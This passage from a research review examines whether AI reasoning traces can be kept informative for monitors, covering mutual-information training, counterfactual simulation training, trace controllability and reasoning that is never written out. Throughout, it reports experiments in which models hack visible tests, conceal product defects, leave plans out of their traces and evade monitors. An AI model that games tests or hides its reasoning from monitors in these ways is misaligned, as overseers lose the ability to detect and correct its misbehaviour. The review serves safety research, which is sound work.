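It also limits how far the model can change what it does after a given trace. Without a limit, the model could earn the reward with a private code, for example by storing the test answers whenever its plan began with "okay". The limit is on the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. If the original model writes each of two programs half the time after a certain trace, and the new model writes them 80% and 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.36. The limit in the coding experiment below was 0.4, which allows this shift but not one to 85% and 15% (0.49).

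The reward updates only the trace tokens, and the limit updates only the output tokens. A trace can become more informative in two ways. The model can describe the same misbehaviour more openly, which the researchers call revelation, or it can switch to behaviour that its traces describe accurately, which they call replacement. The objective doesn't favour either.

### Repairing damaged traces

The researchers tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative through earlier training. In the coding test, they started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. They used hidden tests to identify which of its programs were genuine solutions. The table compares that model with versions trained further.

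| | Hacks | Genuine passes | Hacks the monitor flagged | Other programs it flagged | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
| Reward for length only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

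Hacks the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because there was less hacking. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

The model wrote more correct programs even though nothing rewarded correctness. This is probably because a program that stores the visible answers is much the same whatever the trace contains, so its trace receives little reward, while a general solution depends more on the plan before it. The researchers also had each version of the model write code from the other's traces. Given the retrained model's traces, the original model wrote correct code about as often as the retrained one did, so nearly all of the gain came from the traces. This fits the pretraining view, since the original model already had the ability and training only had to find traces that brought it out.

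The reward for length hardly helped the monitor, but it raised genuine passes by 15 points, about two-fifths of the full method's gain. Some of the improvement in the programs may therefore come from longer traces, though the improvement in monitoring doesn't.

The second model was GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-support agent. The researchers first fine-tuned it on synthetic documents, following a method from Haskins and colleagues. The documents trained it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor that reads traces and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected concealment. The model learned to write less revealing traces, even though none of the documents contained an example of an obfuscated one.

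After 700 steps with the information reward, the model denied a defect in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. Undetected denials fell from about a third of cases to under 2%. The traces did not get longer, and rewarding length mostly made the model refuse to answer. Disclosure recovered only partly, to 74.6% of cases, compared with 98.8% before the synthetic documents. In 43% of the test scenarios, the model still denied the defect in at least one of four attempts.

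The third experiment, on compression, gives weaker evidence. A length penalty had shortened GPT-OSS-120B's traces, and a judge's rating of their coverage and legibility had fallen. On graduate-level science questions, the new stage recovered 56% of the lost rating and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost rating. A reward for length did about as well in this setting. Ratings from three judges rose, but ratings of this kind also rose in Anwar and colleagues' earlier experiments when a monitor's bonus was making traces less informative about hacks. The compression results therefore show that the traces became more complete, but not whether they would expose misbehaviour.

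Compression had lowered accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the repair stage raised it to 64.2%. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward, because a trace can be informative without resembling what people would write.

The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately damaged, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor read part of each trace and predicted whether the model would comply with a harmful request. Its balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) rose by 5 to 11 points. The gain on SORRY-Bench was the most convincing, because the model gave unsafe responses about as often as before, so better behaviour alone doesn't explain the gain.

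The researchers also claim that training makes traces more likely to contain reasoning that affects the answer, but the evidence is thin. On a set of ethical dilemmas, for instance, the share of such traces rose from 15% to 18%, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

### Is this training on the trace?

The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* counts as training on the trace by any ordinary definition, because the reward depends on the trace and changes the probability of its tokens. Many developers have avoided such training for the reasons given in the previous section. In their summary of the paper, Bakker and Anwar respond that the method avoids "training against the monitor". No monitor gives the model feedback, so training doesn't teach it what any particular monitor misses. They also concede in the paper that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate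 its traces.

The answer is fairly persuasive for the failure that worried OpenAI and Google, in which penalizing plans to cheat rewards the model for leaving them out of its trace. Under the information reward, a trace that openly plans a hack can score as well as one that plans an honest solution, so the model gains nothing by omitting the plan. Other methods retain more of the old risk. The reinforcement-learning version of *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for example, takes its reward from a judge model, although its evaluation uses different monitors.

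Another weakness of the information reward is that it depends on how well a trace predicts the model's output, not on whether the trace gives the real reason for it. Suppose a user's opinion leads a model to choose option B, but the trace gives a medical argument for B and doesn't mention the user. The trace still predicts the output perfectly, so it earns full reward. A monitor may not need the real reason to detect dangerous actions, but it does to detect bias or flattery.

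Computation is also a practical obstacle, because the algorithm has to score every output after every trace in its group, which means 256 scores for a group of 16. This is manageable for short answers, but the researchers expect it to require increasingly more compute for agents that work over many steps. They also haven't shown that the gains persist through further training, so a developer would probably have to run this stage last.

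### Training models to admit what influenced them

Other methods directly train models to state what influenced their answers. One is verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to Hase and Potts (2026) in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the method starts with traces in which a monitor missed the influence of a cue, such as a hint about the answer. A language model rewrites these traces to mention the cue, and the original model trains on the rewritten versions.

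Hase and Potts's own method, counterfactual simulation training, also corrects false confessions. It has four main steps:

1. Run the model on a question with a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and again without the cue.
2. Give a second model, the simulator, the trace and answer from the run with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer from the run without it.
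3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its trace to be open about the cue's role, and keep trying, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Train the model toward the traces that led to correct predictions and away from those that didn't.

The simulator can predict that the cue will change the answer only if the trace mentions the cue's influence, and a trace that reports an influence the cue didn't have will mislead it. The training neither rewards nor penalizes trusting the professor, so a model may keep deferring to professors as long as its traces disclose it.

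Hase and Potts score a monitor by the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influences it detects and the share of unaffected answers it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 40% of influences and clears 90% of unaffected answers would score 60%. Their training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, more than explaining the test to the model in its prompt did. In a direct comparison, their method raised the score by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. One possible reason is that verbalization fine-tuning corrects only missed influences, while the score also counts false alarms.

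Rewriting traces was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The growth rule suggests that this is because reinforcement learning has few admissions to reinforce when a model almost never admits to following a cue, while a rewritten trace supplies one immediately.

The improvement depended heavily on the kind of influence and didn't carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. When the researchers replaced cues with general variations on a question, such as asking about a different mixture or swapping "most" for "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The models seem to have learned to disclose one family of influences, with little sign that they learned to disclose influences in general.

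Verbalization fine-tuning and the cue-based version of counterfactual simulation training require examples of the influence, and reward description training, described earlier, requires an accurate guess about the reward. Mutual-information training does not require developers to know in advance what to look for, which is its main advantage if they are worried about misbehaviour nobody has anticipated.

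### Whether models can shape their traces on request

Training for candour would be much less useful if a model could write open traces during tests and misleading ones when it had something to hide. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on a simpler form of this ability, called controllability, which is measured by how often a model follows instructions about the form or wording of its trace.

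The researchers built a test suite, CoT-Control, with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined a problem from an existing benchmark, in areas such as science, programming or tool use, with one instruction about the trace. The model might have to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. Across 13 reasoning models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

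Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised it on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new instructions.

Some researchers find these low scores reassuring because concealment seems to require the same control over the trace. A model that can't avoid a word when asked to probably can't plan a hack in writing while keeping every sign of it out of the text. This argument is reasonable for hacks that need written planning, but it has little bearing on those that don't. Yan and Hewitt's models left their hacks out of the trace without any apparent effort to control it. Low controllability is evidence against concealment, but a trace can also mislead through omission or mistaken self-description.

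OpenAI acknowledges that the test is only a proxy. The ideal test would check whether models that already pursued harmful goals could evade a monitor. Writing entirely in lowercase may also be harder or easier than leaving out one topic.

Trace length also affects the scores, since a longer trace has more chances to break a rule. In an appendix, *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a relation from the CoT-Control research in which compliance is roughly proportional to $L^{-0.368}$, where $L$ is the length of the trace. Doubling the length would then cut compliance by about 23%. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on mathematics cut a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score by more than a factor of ten. Length alone would explain that drop only if the traces had become about 500 times as long, so the training probably also reduced the model's control in some other way.

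The same appendix reports a test of whether training for informative traces makes models better at manipulating them. Compression with a length penalty had raised GPT-OSS-120B's compliance from 3.2% to 6.1%, after adjusting for length. Training for informative traces then left it at 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on how much the model could change. This training therefore had little effect on controllability, but the earlier length penalty may have nearly doubled it, which gives developers another reason to be careful with such penalties.

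Low controllability may not last. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites work in which a small amount of fine-tuning, or stronger prompts with examples, raised controllability scores. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. According to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), the increase during reinforcement learning occurred in GPT-6 Astra-class models (OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026). Models fine-tuned on traces from a more controllable teacher also became more controllable.

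The finding about reinforcement learning and the seemingly contradictory one from March concern very different training. The OLMo run used only mathematics problems, where following instructions about the trace would have earned no reward. Frontier runs include many more kinds of task, and some may reward following instructions closely, which could carry over to instructions about the trace. If so, the effect of reinforcement learning on controllability depends on the tasks, and developers could measure it task by task.

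It is less clear how much a rise in controllability matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* calls its effect on monitorability an open question, although it cites one study in which controllability predicted obfuscation after training on documents about monitoring. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, apparently harmless training to adopt a persona made models' traces less informative, even though the training included no examples of concealment. The same paper found that prompting these models to be transparent could make their traces more informative. Controllability can therefore help developers get more informative traces, but it can also help models conceal information. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

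### Reasoning without a written trace

Korbak and colleagues' stronger reason to trust traces was necessity, the idea that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text. How much protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing anything. OpenAI found in the November study that this ability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and pretraining mainly aims to lower it. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. The researchers call both unwritten reasoning and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

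This is a problem for the view that developers can keep traces informative, because the cause is better pretraining. A developer loses little by not grading traces, but few would choose to pretrain a worse model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all frontier developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their models can do without a trace, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see how quickly models' need for a trace is shrinking.

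GPT-6 Astra has made the question more urgent. According to its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The model is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of its layers several times and so can do more steps of reasoning between written words. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to report monitorability.

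The loops may not be the cause. In an essay that appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that stronger models write shorter traces because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which makes it less likely that architecture alone caused a sudden leap in unwritten reasoning. But Raschka's explanation concerns length, and the system card describes a loss of incriminating content, which fewer mistakes wouldn't obviously cause.

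The trend also appears outside OpenAI's tests. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models.

Better unwritten reasoning may also weaken the information reward. Mutual information can't exceed $H(O\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the trace. If a model would choose the same one of two answers 99.9% of the time whatever its trace said, no trace could carry more than about 0.008 nats of information about the answer, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A candid trace would then earn almost the same reward as an empty one. A trace could still carry information about the wording of a long output, but that would be of little use to a monitor.

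Counterfactual simulation training doesn't have this limit, because it compares answers to different prompts. If a model always gives one answer with a cue and another without it, there is still a difference for its trace to explain. The method does, however, require someone to think of the cue.
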